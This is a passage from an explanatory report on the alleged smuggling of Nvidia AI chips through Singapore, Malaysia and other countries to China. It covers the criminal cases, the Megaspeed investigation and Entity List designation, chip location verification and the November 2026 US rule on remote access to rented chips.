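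In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim. By then the police had investigated 22 people and companies, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026). In July prosecutors charged four companies and added counts against all four people. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) alleges that Wei, Woon and Lim misled Dell, Super Micro and a third supplier, Asus, between November 2023 and February 2025. It also alleges that Li told Super Micro that his company, Luxuriate Your Life, would keep its servers and lease them to other firms. Neoclouds ordinarily lease out servers, so the statement would have sounded plausible.

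*Nvidia chips case* (Alkhatib, 2026) reports that Wei alone now faces 11 charges, including three for money laundering. Police have seized or frozen assets worth more than S$56 million (about US$43 million), including a house they value at S$55 million. They allege that about S$38 million of the money Wei used to buy it came from crime.

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts. The charges concern money laundering by two companies in which he was a key officer, according to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* (2026). The companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026). If each server held eight chips, as Nvidia's standard server does, the total would be about 7,300 chips. Dividing the $250 million by 917 gives about $273,000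 a server, a believable price for a machine with eight H100s. But the police have not said that the $250 million and the 917 refer to the same servers.

No court has reached a verdict, and Singapore has still not announced where the servers ended up. In a statement on 12 November 2026, the ministry blamed this partly on a lack of foreign records. It complained that Super Micro had cooperated with police only to a limited extent, and that American authorities had provided little help with the company despite requests since July 2025. A few days later Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, said the two governments had agreed to keep talking about the investigations, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026). Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing, according to The Edge Singapore. Police are also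 still investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company.

### The American prosecutions

American prosecutors can charge the illegal export itself. Three of their cases from 2025 and 2026 involve Southeast Asia.

| Court and date of charges | Defendants | Alleged value | Stop in Southeast Asia |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, August 2025 | Chuan Geng, Shiwei Yang | Tens of millions of dollars | Malaysia or Singapore |
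| Florida, November 2025 | Hon Ning Ho, Brian Raymond, Cham Li, Jing Chen | $3.89 million | Malaysia and Thailand |
| New York, March 2026 | Yih-Shyan Liaw, Ruei-Tsang Chang, Ting-Wei Sun | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million diverted | A buyer in an unnamed country |

The New York case is by far the largest. Liaw co-founded Super Micro and sat on its board, Chang managed its Taiwan office, and Sun was an outside broker. In a March 2026 press release, *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that Liaw and Chang had a Southeast Asian company order servers as though for its own use. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Taiwan, then to the Southeast Asian company, and finally to China in unmarked boxes.

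The Southeast Asian company spent $2.5 billion on servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often give that figure as the size of the smuggling scheme, but prosecutors do not claim to have traced every server to China. The only period for which they value the diversion is late April to mid-May 2025, when they say servers worth at least $510 million went to China.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His plea is strong evidence that there was a scheme, but it does not prove Liaw's role. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and is due in court in May 2027. Sun must testify if prosecutors ask him to, and the court has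 set his sentencing for September 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Chang remains at large. Super Micro is not a defendant and has cut ties with all three men.

The Florida case involves far less money. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that the four defendants exported chips through Malaysia and Thailand between September 2023 and November 2025, using a company called Janford Realtor as a front. Prosecutors say Janford never completed a property deal. Raymond ran an Alabama hardware distributor that bought the equipment lawfully and sold it to Janford, according to Tom's Hardware.

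Prosecutors in California accuse Geng and Yang of exporting H100s and other technology without licences from October 2022 to July 2025, according to GigaLaw's *Chinese Nationals in California Charged with Illegally Shipping AI Chips*. *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (Clough, 2026) reports that a federal court in California sentenced a Chinese national in June 2026 to a year and a day in prison for conspiring to export AI chips to China. The maximum sentence for conspiring to violate the export-control law is 20 years.

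Smugglers also use routes outside Southeast Asia. In Texas, Alan Hsu and his company Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025 in a case that, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, involved at least $160 million in actual and attempted exports. Two other men charged in the scheme, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China. In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan indicted nine people, alleging that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips had entered China. In the newest American indictment, unsealed on 8 December 2026, prosecutors accuse the Chinese executive Shuwei Shao of diverting servers on behalf of Megaspeed, according to CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026).

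These cases all involve physical diversion, in which a believable business orders hardware that someone else receives. BIS had no licence applications to check for sales to ordinary buyers in Malaysia or Singapore, and prosecutors in Los Angeles said that some of the shipping papers looked valid when the goods left the United States. The main safeguard at that stage was the seller's own compliance staff, whose employer wanted the sale. In the New York case, a senior executive at the seller allegedly helped deceive those staff.

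### Singapore's share of Nvidia's revenue

People who suspect large-scale smuggling often point to Nvidia's accounts. In the financial year ending in January 2025, Nvidia recorded about $23.7 billion of revenue, or 18% of its total, from customers billed in Singapore. This is a very large sum for a country of six million people that had restricted new data centres for years.

Nvidia's Singapore revenue is counted by where the company sends the invoice, and the chips usually go somewhere else. If an American cloud company buys $1 billion of chips for a site in Texas and pays through its Singapore office, the full amount counts as Singapore revenue. Nvidia said in August 2025 that US-based customers accounted for more than 99% of the data-centre computing revenue it had billed to Singapore in the latest quarter.

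Tan See Leng, then Singapore's second trade minister, told parliament in February 2025 that products physically delivered to the country made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. One per cent of that year's $130.5 billion is $1.3 billion, which is much less than $23.7 billion but more than three times the value of the transactions in the fraud case. Tan's answer therefore does not rule out smuggling either.

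The servers in the fraud case probably did not appear in Nvidia's Singapore figure, because the accused allegedly bought them from Dell, Super Micro and Asus. Nvidia would have recorded its own sale in the place where it billed the server maker or the factory that assembled the machines. The Singapore figure could therefore be high without any smuggling, and smuggling could rise without changing it. Comparing the number of servers delivered to each country with the number running there would be much more useful, but no government publishes both.

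### How many chips reach China

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. They used press investigations and other public evidence. Their range is wide mainly because they had to judge how much smuggling went unreported.

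In July 2025 the Financial Times examined sales contracts and company filings, spoke to people involved in the trade, and found that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in the three months after Washington tightened its controls that April. If each chip cost $60,000, including its share of the server, $1 billion would buy about 17,000 chips, or 67,000 a year at the same pace. That is less than half the CNAS median. However, many of the chips were Blackwells, each of which can do a little over twice as many operations a second as an H100. In computing power, 67,000 Blackwells would match around 150,000 H100s.

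The New York indictment can be used to check both estimates. Prosecutors say one scheme sent $510 million of servers to China in a few weeks. At $60,000 a chip, those servers would contain about 8,500 chips, nearly the low end of the CNAS range for a whole year. They would also account for half of the Financial Times's $1 billion, in less than a third of the time. If the allegation is true, the newspaper's minimum is probably well below the real total, and the CNAS low end of 10,000 chips a year is much too low for 2025.

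This evidence does not establish an upper limit on smuggling, because prosecutors see only the schemes they discover, and they discover large or careless ones more easily. Nvidia has disputed that smuggling happens on this scale, and in December 2025 it called reports of such schemes "far-fetched", according to Gizmodo. Prosecutors say Sun was preparing a warehouse of fake servers for an American inspector that same month.

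### What an inspection can show

An end-use check is a visit to confirm that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be and are being used as declared. In the New York case, prosecutors allege deception during two such checks. In August 2025, Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the Southeast Asian buyer's premises. Prosecutors say these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already gone to China. In December, some of the same replicas were allegedly in place for a visit by a US Commerce Department inspector. Prosecutors say Sun also lied to the inspector in person.

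Checking all 2,107 servers at ten minutes each would take one person almost nine weeks. Sampling is far quicker. If 5% of the servers were missing or fake, testing 45 chosen at random would give a 90% chance of finding at least one of those. If all of them were fake, testing one would be enough. But the inspector has to switch on each machine tested and identify its chips electronically, because counting boxes or reading labels would not reveal a good replica.

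BIS also has few people to send. In early 2025 it had one export control officer for Southeast Asia, based in Singapore. Its whole budget that fiscal year was about $191 million, 37% of the value of the servers allegedly sent to China in those few weeks of spring. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) similarly compares the agency's funding with the trade it polices.

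More officers would help, but they would still need cooperation abroad. BIS has no police powers in Malaysia or Singapore, and its check on Megaspeed in June 2025 was voluntary. Malaysia has since begun requiring its own permits to export such chips, which gives its officials a reason to inspect too. Even an honest inspection shows only what is there that day, and a buyer who passes can ship the servers out a month later.

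### Measuring where a chip is

Location verification would let BIS or the manufacturer check a chip far more often than an inspector could visit. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted computer at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key built into it and sends it back, and the computer measures how long the reply took. The signal had to go there and back in that time, so

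maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the trusted computer is in Singapore, the chip is supposed to be in Johor, and the reply arrives 1 millisecond after the query. Signals travel through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres a millisecond, so a 1-millisecond round trip means the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A cautious examiner would use the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometres a millisecond, in case part of the route is by radio. That raises the limit to 150 kilometres, so the chip can't be in China. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre.

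If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away through fibre, which is far enough to be in Shenzhen, or it could be in Johor behind a slow connection. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply removes much of this doubt, because congestion can only add time. Although a quick reply proves that the chip is near, a slow one by itself is only a reason for an inspector to visit.

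The method needs trusted computers close to the data centres, especially near China. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from the Chinese border, so only a reply within about a millisecond would rule out a move across the border. The method also depends on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted it could reply from Johor while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggled chip that never connects to the internet would not reply, although a long failure to reply would itself be suspicious. Even if a chip passes every test, a Chinese customer could still be renting it remotely.

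### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, and a bipartisan group of representatives introduced a House version. As introduced, the bill would require exporters to equip advanced chips with some form of location verification within 180 days of enactment. They would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

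Nvidia objects to governments requiring hidden controls in its products. It argued in August 2025 that building "kill switches" or backdoors into chips would help hackers, because anyone who discovered the mechanism could attack every chip that had it. Supporters of the bill reply that a chip can report its location without giving anyone the power to switch it off. They are right about the basic requirement, since the timing test above needs only a signed reply. But the bill also ordered a study of further security mechanisms, so Nvidia has some reason to worry about what the government might require later.

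Tracking could also cause Nvidia to lose customers. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in its H20 chip, citing American lawmakers' calls for tracking. Buyers elsewhere might prefer chips that do not send information to a foreign government, even if the feature is harmless. Supporters can answer that cloud companies already monitor their machines closely, and that a lawful owner loses little by confirming which country a server is in.

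Nvidia has since shown that the idea is workable. In December 2025 it confirmed that it had developed software that can estimate a chip's location, partly from signal delays. Installation is optional, so the software helps honest operators track their own equipment but does little for enforcement, because a smuggler would not install it.

The bill had not become law by November 2025, when one of its sponsors cited the Florida arrests in urging its passage, according to *Tech company CTO and others indicted for exporting Nvidia chips to China*. If it is not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Even if it is enacted, the 180-day deadline would apply mainly to new exports. It would not affect chips already in China, since nobody there has any reason to install an update that reports their location.

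## Megaspeed: the Singapore cloud company on the US blacklist

Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, links the rental business in Johor with the suspected smuggling to China. Its affiliates imported billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware, and one of its largest customers was a unit of the Chinese company Alibaba. On 23 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, citing a risk of diversion. A US indictment unsealed on 8 December accuses the executive Shuwei Shao of diverting servers on Megaspeed's behalf. The accusation is unproven, and no court has ruled on whether Megaspeed sent chips to China.

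### From gaming company to chip buyer

Megaspeed registered in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of the Chinese gaming company 7Road. It split from 7Road in March 2023, when it took the name Megaspeed and Huang Le Limited became its owner, according to Liang (2026), in *Megaspeed on US blacklist*. Huang Le is another name for Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who was Megaspeed's managing director from March to November 2023. That November, a new company, Swiftdata, became Megaspeed's sole owner. Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, is the only listed director of both companies.

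Ownership matters because BIS's licence requirement for companies with a Chinese parent took effect in the same month. The company register shows a Singaporean parent, but it is a poor guide to who ran Megaspeed, because Alice Huang clearly stayed involved after she stopped being a director. US officials describe her as chief executive in June 2025, and Megaspeed says she left on 30 August 2025. Her involvement would not by itself make the company Chinese under the rule, which disregards managers' nationality.

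Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its founding, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), and Megaspeed later became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. Liang cites another Bloomberg finding that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025.

Megaspeed's first large purchases came mostly from Aivres Systems, a California server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, one of China's biggest server makers. The US government had put Inspur on the Entity List in 2023 over concerns that it was acquiring American technology for China's military. The listing restricted exports to Inspur but did not stop Aivres, an American company, from buying chips in the US and selling servers to a Singaporean customer.

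### The investigations

The US Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after it found suspicious activity while monitoring the chip trade. The Department of Justice (2026) described what followed in a joint statement with Commerce. In May 2025, investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its own "no sell" list, and BIS agents carried out an end-use check at the company with Singaporean officers and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. The statement does not give the results of the check.

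The two departments were also responding to press reports that the case had stalled. The New York Times and Bloomberg had reported that Commerce's investigation stopped or changed hands after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators in August 2025 and mentioned a senior Commerce official (吳, 2026, *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*). Commerce officials deny that the senior official interfered or told investigators to share information with Nvidia (黃, 2026, *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查*). Both sides agree that the Justice Department took over, but they disagree about whether it did so as a routine step after the June check or because Nvidia had contacted investigators.

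Singapore's police looked into suspected false declarations over server purchases, the same kind of offence as in the fraud case against Aperia's executives. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), they found insufficient evidence against Alice Huang but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role. Singapore has barred her from returning. The police are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

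Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it ran a "legitimate and lawful business". In November 2026 it hired an American law firm to count its chips and check its compliance with export controls. An honest count would help answer the main question about Megaspeed, which is whether the chips it bought are where they should be.

### What the $13.3 billion consists of

In December 2026 Reuters described internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) carries the report and gives the total in Singapore dollars in its headline. It notes that the records do not show any hardware reaching China. They also do not identify who used the computing power.

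The total is much larger than the value of the hardware Megaspeed received. It includes deposits, amendments to earlier contracts, loans, and rent for buildings. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists the largest entries, which fall into four groups.

| Kind of entry | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Deposits and computing contracts with Alibaba's unit Apex | $5.7 billion |
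| Equipment bought from outside suppliers | $2.6 billion |
| Data-centre leases and proposals in Malaysia | $1.9 billion |
| Agreements between Megaspeed's own companies | $0.3 billion |
| Remaining entries | $2.8 billion |

So equipment purchases account for only about a fifth of the total. If all the remaining entries were also purchases, the figure would be $5.4 billion. Bloomberg's $4.6 billion of imports fits within that range, although it covers a slightly different period.

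The total also counts some hardware twice, once when Megaspeed buys it and again when a customer rents it. In July 2025 Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, recorded an $804 million order with Aivres for 249 "modules" of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell product, and $136 million for additional components. A separate entry records a $1.1 billion agreement to supply Apex with 44,820 petaflops of computing capacity by 28 February 2026. A petaflop here is a quadrillion operations a second. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 chips and can do about 180 petaflops of 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, and

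44,820 ÷ 180 = 249

The match is almost certainly not a coincidence. The modules must be full racks, and Megaspeed was ordering them for Apex. Counting both sides of that deal adds about $2 billion to the total, for hardware costing $940 million. Likewise, Speedmatrix ordered 2,248 H200 servers for $547 million, and Apex signed a $445 million agreement for 2,248 modules.

The orders with Aivres give a better idea of how many chips were involved. The table assumes the standard eight chips in each H100 or H200 server.

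| Speedmatrix's orders with Aivres | Value | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| 249 GB300 racks, with additional components | $940 million | 17,900 |
| 2,362 H100 servers | $578 million | 18,900 |
| 2,248 H200 servers | $547 million | 18,000 |
| 1,088 H100 servers | $265 million | 8,700 |
| 818 H200 servers | $199 million | 6,500 |
| Total | $2.5 billion | 70,000 |

Reuters could not establish which orders the supplier fulfilled. The GB300 order is the most doubtful, because Speedmatrix placed it a month after Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. If Aivres delivered those racks, Nvidia's decision failed to stop a sale of its newest chips through a server maker. Nvidia told Reuters that it had not yet finished vetting Aivres and had no plans to supply it.

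### Alibaba's deposits

Apex Enterprise Solutions, the Alibaba unit, registered in Singapore in July 2023. Megaspeed's records list it mainly as a customer for computing power, under an agreement that runs to March 2028. Two amendments from March 2025 list deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 systems with Blackwell chips. If these systems are also racks of 72 chips, the entries cover 44,000 to 76,000 chips, depending on whether the second amendment adds to the first or overlaps with it.

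Each deposit works out at about $3.45 million per system. The GB300 racks from Aivres cost $3.2 million each, or $3.8 million with the additional components, so Apex was putting down roughly the full price of the hardware before using it. Apex did pay at least some money, since Reuters had earlier reported that it paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance for computing capacity in Southeast Asia.

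Culper Research, an American short-seller, alleged in May 2026 that Alibaba may have used Apex to finance Megaspeed's chip purchases. Culper stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, so its claims call for caution, but corporate records support part of the story. In June 2024 Speedmatrix pledged IT and network equipment to Apex as security, giving Apex a claim on the equipment if Speedmatrix broke the contract (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026.

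None of this was necessarily illegal. Renting chips abroad was lawful under BIS's old opinions on cloud computing, and a customer may reasonably pay in advance when the supplier must buy billions of dollars' worth of equipment for it. Lenders routinely take security over equipment. The legal question is whether Apex was really renting, because Apex has a Chinese parent and would have needed a licence to receive the servers itself. A lawyer for Megaspeed would stress that the deposits were refundable and that Speedmatrix kept the machines. A prosecutor would ask who chose the hardware, who could order its removal, and who would get it when the agreement ended. If Speedmatrix had defaulted and Apex had taken the pledged servers, that transfer would have needed a licence too.

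*Malaysia to warn data centres over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL data centre in Johor. Megaspeed's records include a seven-year, $897 million agreement with YTL from May 2025 for 96 megawatts of capacity. If the newspaper's account is accurate, at least some of the chips stayed in Malaysia and were used as Megaspeed intended when it bought them. That would be evidence of remote access and evidence that Megaspeed did not exist only to smuggle chips, but it would not account for the rest of the hardware.

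Alibaba says Apex has never diverted chips subject to US restrictions. That denial covers smuggling, but it does not rule out that Alibaba trained models on a very large number of rented chips. Such arrangements now require a licence under the rule that BIS brought into force on 19 November 2026, four days before it filed the listing.

### Where the chips went

Suspicion of Megaspeed rests on three pieces of evidence. The first is that it reportedly imported more hardware than the data centres it is known to use could hold.

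Megaspeed's records allow a rough check of whether its known data-centre leases could power the hardware it imported. The 6,516 H100 and H200 servers in the Aivres orders would draw at most 66 megawatts, at 10.2 kilowatts each. The GB300 racks, at about 140 kilowatts each, would draw another 35 megawatts. Together, this $2.5 billion of hardware would need about 100 megawatts, and the full $4.6 billion of imports would need about 185 if it had the same mix of chips. The YTL agreement covers 96 megawatts. Three smaller Malaysian leases in the records, worth $241 million together, would add about 26 megawatts if their price and contract length matched YTL's, or more if the contracts were shorter. That leaves roughly a third of the imports with no obvious data centre to run them.

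Smuggling is only one possible explanation for the gap. Some servers may have gone to Megaspeed's projects in Thailand and Indonesia, which included 85 racks of GB200 servers that it planned to install in Bangkok in April 2025. Others may have been in storage while a developer finished the building. Trade records may also count a server twice if it moves from one country to another. The gap would be much larger, however, if YTL's 96 megawatts were not ready by the end of 2025. The gap is a good reason to send inspectors, but it is weak evidence of how many chips are in China.

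The second piece of evidence comes from Indonesia, where police searched the premises of PT Megaspeed International, the local subsidiary, earlier in 2026 after the FBI asked for help tracing Nvidia chips. They found server racks but no AI chips, according to an unnamed senior official cited in *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026). The racks seemed never to have been unpacked.

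If the official is right, Megaspeed had not installed chips in those racks, but the search does not show that any chips ever arrived. Megaspeed's records mention an Indonesian project for Apex with 625 systems. If that project had stalled before delivery, one would expect to find unopened racks. It is unclear whether police found the racks at the company's office in Jakarta or at the data-centre space it rents 45 kilometres to the east.

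The same official said that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that investigators believed much of it then went on to China, possibly by private jet. The police declined to comment. Private jets seem unlikely for that much equipment. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so the 6,516 H100 and H200 servers in the Aivres orders would weigh nearly 850 tonnes. A large business jet can carry two or three tonnes, so moving them all would take about 300 flights or more. Smugglers could remove the chips and ship only those, but then one would expect police to find stripped servers, not unused racks. Smaller shipments by air are still quite possible. The official's account is also hard to reconcile with the report that Speedmatrix was running chips in Johor, unless the Johor site was a small part of the business.

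The third piece of evidence is the strongest sign that restricted chips reached China, but its connection to Megaspeed is the least clear. In November 2026 Bloomberg found loan documents listing Blackwell hardware for a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, which has ties to Alice Huang and Megaspeed. One company, Shanghai Shuoyao, had pledged a GB300 rack to a bank for a 96 million yuan ($14 million) loan. Another, Shanghai Kezhan, described a GB200 server at the site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Sending either product to China has always required a US licence.

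Bloomberg entered the rack's serial number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built it, as Stan (2026) explains in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*. Gigabyte declined to name the rack's first buyer. Kezhan also listed 32 servers with H200 chips, when BIS still denied licences for H200 sales to China by default.

The borrower could have lied about its collateral, since a serial number proves that a rack exists but not that it is in Shanghai. But a false filing with a real serial number would be a strange and risky fraud, so the hardware is probably there. The loan also suggests that there is more hardware than this one rack, because $14 million would buy about four GB300 racks at the prices in Megaspeed's records. If Shuoyao pledged no other equipment, the rack must be worth several times more in China than in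 Malaysia.

The documents do not establish that Megaspeed supplied any of this. The GB300 racks in its largest known order came from Aivres, not Gigabyte, and the Shanghai rack may have passed through several owners. Shuoyao says that its ties to Megaspeed are "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". Nvidia says that its transactions complied with the laws in force at the time, according to 中财网's *英伟达Blackwell芯片现身上海关联数据中心* (2026). That could be true even if a later owner smuggled the rack. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier claimed that such racks were too big to smuggle. That claim is harder to defend, because although each rack weighs more than 1,500 kilograms, ordinary freight companies move heavier loads every day.

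### Why the listing came when it did

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed Megaspeed about two years after it began investigating the company and 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it. The Financial Times had reported that Commerce was delaying the listing. According to BIS, a committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. No single department can therefore formally veto a listing, but any one can block a removal.

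Political pressure rose sharply in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November after press reports about his relationship with Alice Huang and her alleged role in smuggling deals. He returned 11 days later. The New York Times and others reported that US officials suspected her of spying for Beijing. Reuters could not verify these accounts, and China calls them groundless and a smear.

The affair probably affected export policy mainly by hastening decisions that BIS was already considering, though it may also have led the agency to make them stricter. BIS filed its new rule on chips and remote access four days after the resignation, and the listing a week after that. Morrison Foerster says the rule came amid worldwide attention to diversion and predictions of intense congressional oversight. But lawyers had already expected some parts of the rule, and officials could hardly have drafted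 all of it in a few days.

### What the listing does

The seven companies are Megaspeed International, its parent Swiftdata, four subsidiaries and Apex. Two of the subsidiaries, Speedmatrix and MSFusion, are Malaysian, and one is Thai. The fourth, PT Megaspeed International, is the Indonesian subsidiary whose racks the police found. BIS listed it under Malaysia, but Malaysia's trade ministry pointed out that it is not a Malaysian company.

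Anyone who wants to send these companies goods, software or technology covered by US export rules now needs a licence, and BIS will presume denial. BIS listed them because it saw a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diverting advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It did not find that any of them had diverted a chip, and the regulations do not require such a finding. Officials need only reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that a company poses this risk. That is a much lower standard than the proof beyond reasonable doubt that prosecutors will need in the case against Shao. The companies had no chance to respond beforehand, since BIS can add names without notice or public comment. Alibaba says it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights and reputation.

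Under the listing, Megaspeed can keep using hardware it already owns, but it will struggle to get American spare parts or software updates. BIS also warns American companies that any dealing with a listed company is a red flag, which will discourage some from doing even lawful business with Megaspeed.

### Does it cover chips made in Taiwan?

News reports generally describe the listing as a broad ban. Bonifacic (2026), in *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, writes that no American company, including Nvidia, can sell technology to Megaspeed without a licence. But Chris McGuire, an export-control specialist and former US official, argues that the listing "has ZERO effect!" because BIS left out the key provision (Raw Story, *'Zero effect!' Expert spots critical flaw in Trump admin's toothless chips crackdown*, 2026).

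The provision is very probably a footnote that BIS adds to some entries, such as Huawei's. An ordinary entry covers only items already subject to US rules. These include anything shipped from the United States and foreign goods with enough American content, usually more than 25% by value. A chip made in Taiwan may be neither. The footnote extends the entry to more foreign-made products if their makers used American technology or tools, as practically all chipmakers do.

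McGuire's criticism is strongest for weaker chips. Without the footnote, a company in Taiwan might not need a licence to sell Speedmatrix a locally made processor that falls below the performance thresholds, even though Speedmatrix is on the list. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Shilov, 2026) identifies the same gap. A buyer could partly make up for lower performance by using more chips, but would need more power and networking equipment.

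It is still too strong to say the listing has "zero effect". Aivres ships from California, so the listing covers its servers regardless of where TSMC made the chips inside them. The foreign direct product rule for advanced chips already applies to H100s and Blackwells shipped directly from Taiwan to many destinations. Since 19 November, sales of those chips to a non-American company in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia have needed a licence with or without the listing. For those sales, the listing adds little to the licence requirement but makes refusal much more likely. BIS could close the gap for weaker chips by adding the footnote to the listing.

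Malaysia's response may hurt Megaspeed more than the licensing rules. On 24 November its investment agency said it would advise every data-centre operator in the country not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them services. Nvidia had stopped direct sales long before, but the chips Megaspeed already has in Malaysia cannot run without a building and power. If operators follow the advice, Speedmatrix will have to shut down its servers or move them, in which case BIS will need to know where they go.

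## The November 2026 US rule on rented chips and five countries

The BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is broader than Malaysia's advice to data-centre operators, which covered only seven companies. It applies to any data centre outside the United States that rents large numbers of advanced chips to Chinese companies. It also requires a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

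BIS issued it as an interim final rule, which takes effect at once but which the agency can revise after hearing from the public. Comments are due by 19 January 2027. Unusually, the Treasury and the White House's National Security Council wrote the text, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super Intelligence" is the current administration's term for AI.)

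Some early news reports got the rule wrong. Garekar (2026), in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, wrote that it would take effect 90 days after publication, but the 90 days apply only to rentals that had already begun. The affected data centres can be in any foreign country and have customers from arms-embargoed countries, but the summary of Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, says the data centres themselves are in the embargoed countries.

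### Licences for large rentals

Under the first part of the rule, anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that the chips will serve a data centre that gives Chinese companies more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. "Chinese" here means any company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a D:5 country.

In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, not just certainty, and officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or avoided learning more. Suppose a neocloud in Johor orders 2,000 H100s and its only known customer is based in Shenzhen. The server maker can't escape the rule by not asking who will use the chips. If the neocloud hides the customer behind a convincing Singaporean front company, the neocloud still has knowledge, though the server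 maker may not.

In the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security therefore tells data centres, chip factories and exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. This includes looking for direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control.

BIS adds up the computing power across "linked data centres", so an operator can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's chips over several buildings. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It suggests that operators consider keeping the machines that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest.

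It is less clear whether to count several customers' chips together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s at one site, they exceed the threshold only when combined. Morrison Foerster describes a limit on what the data centre provides to Chinese "companies", while Wiley describes a limit on what it provides to "an entity". The rule would cover the data centre under the first reading but might not under the second. Morrison Foerster expects companies to raise this question in their comments to BIS.

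### New customers and existing ones

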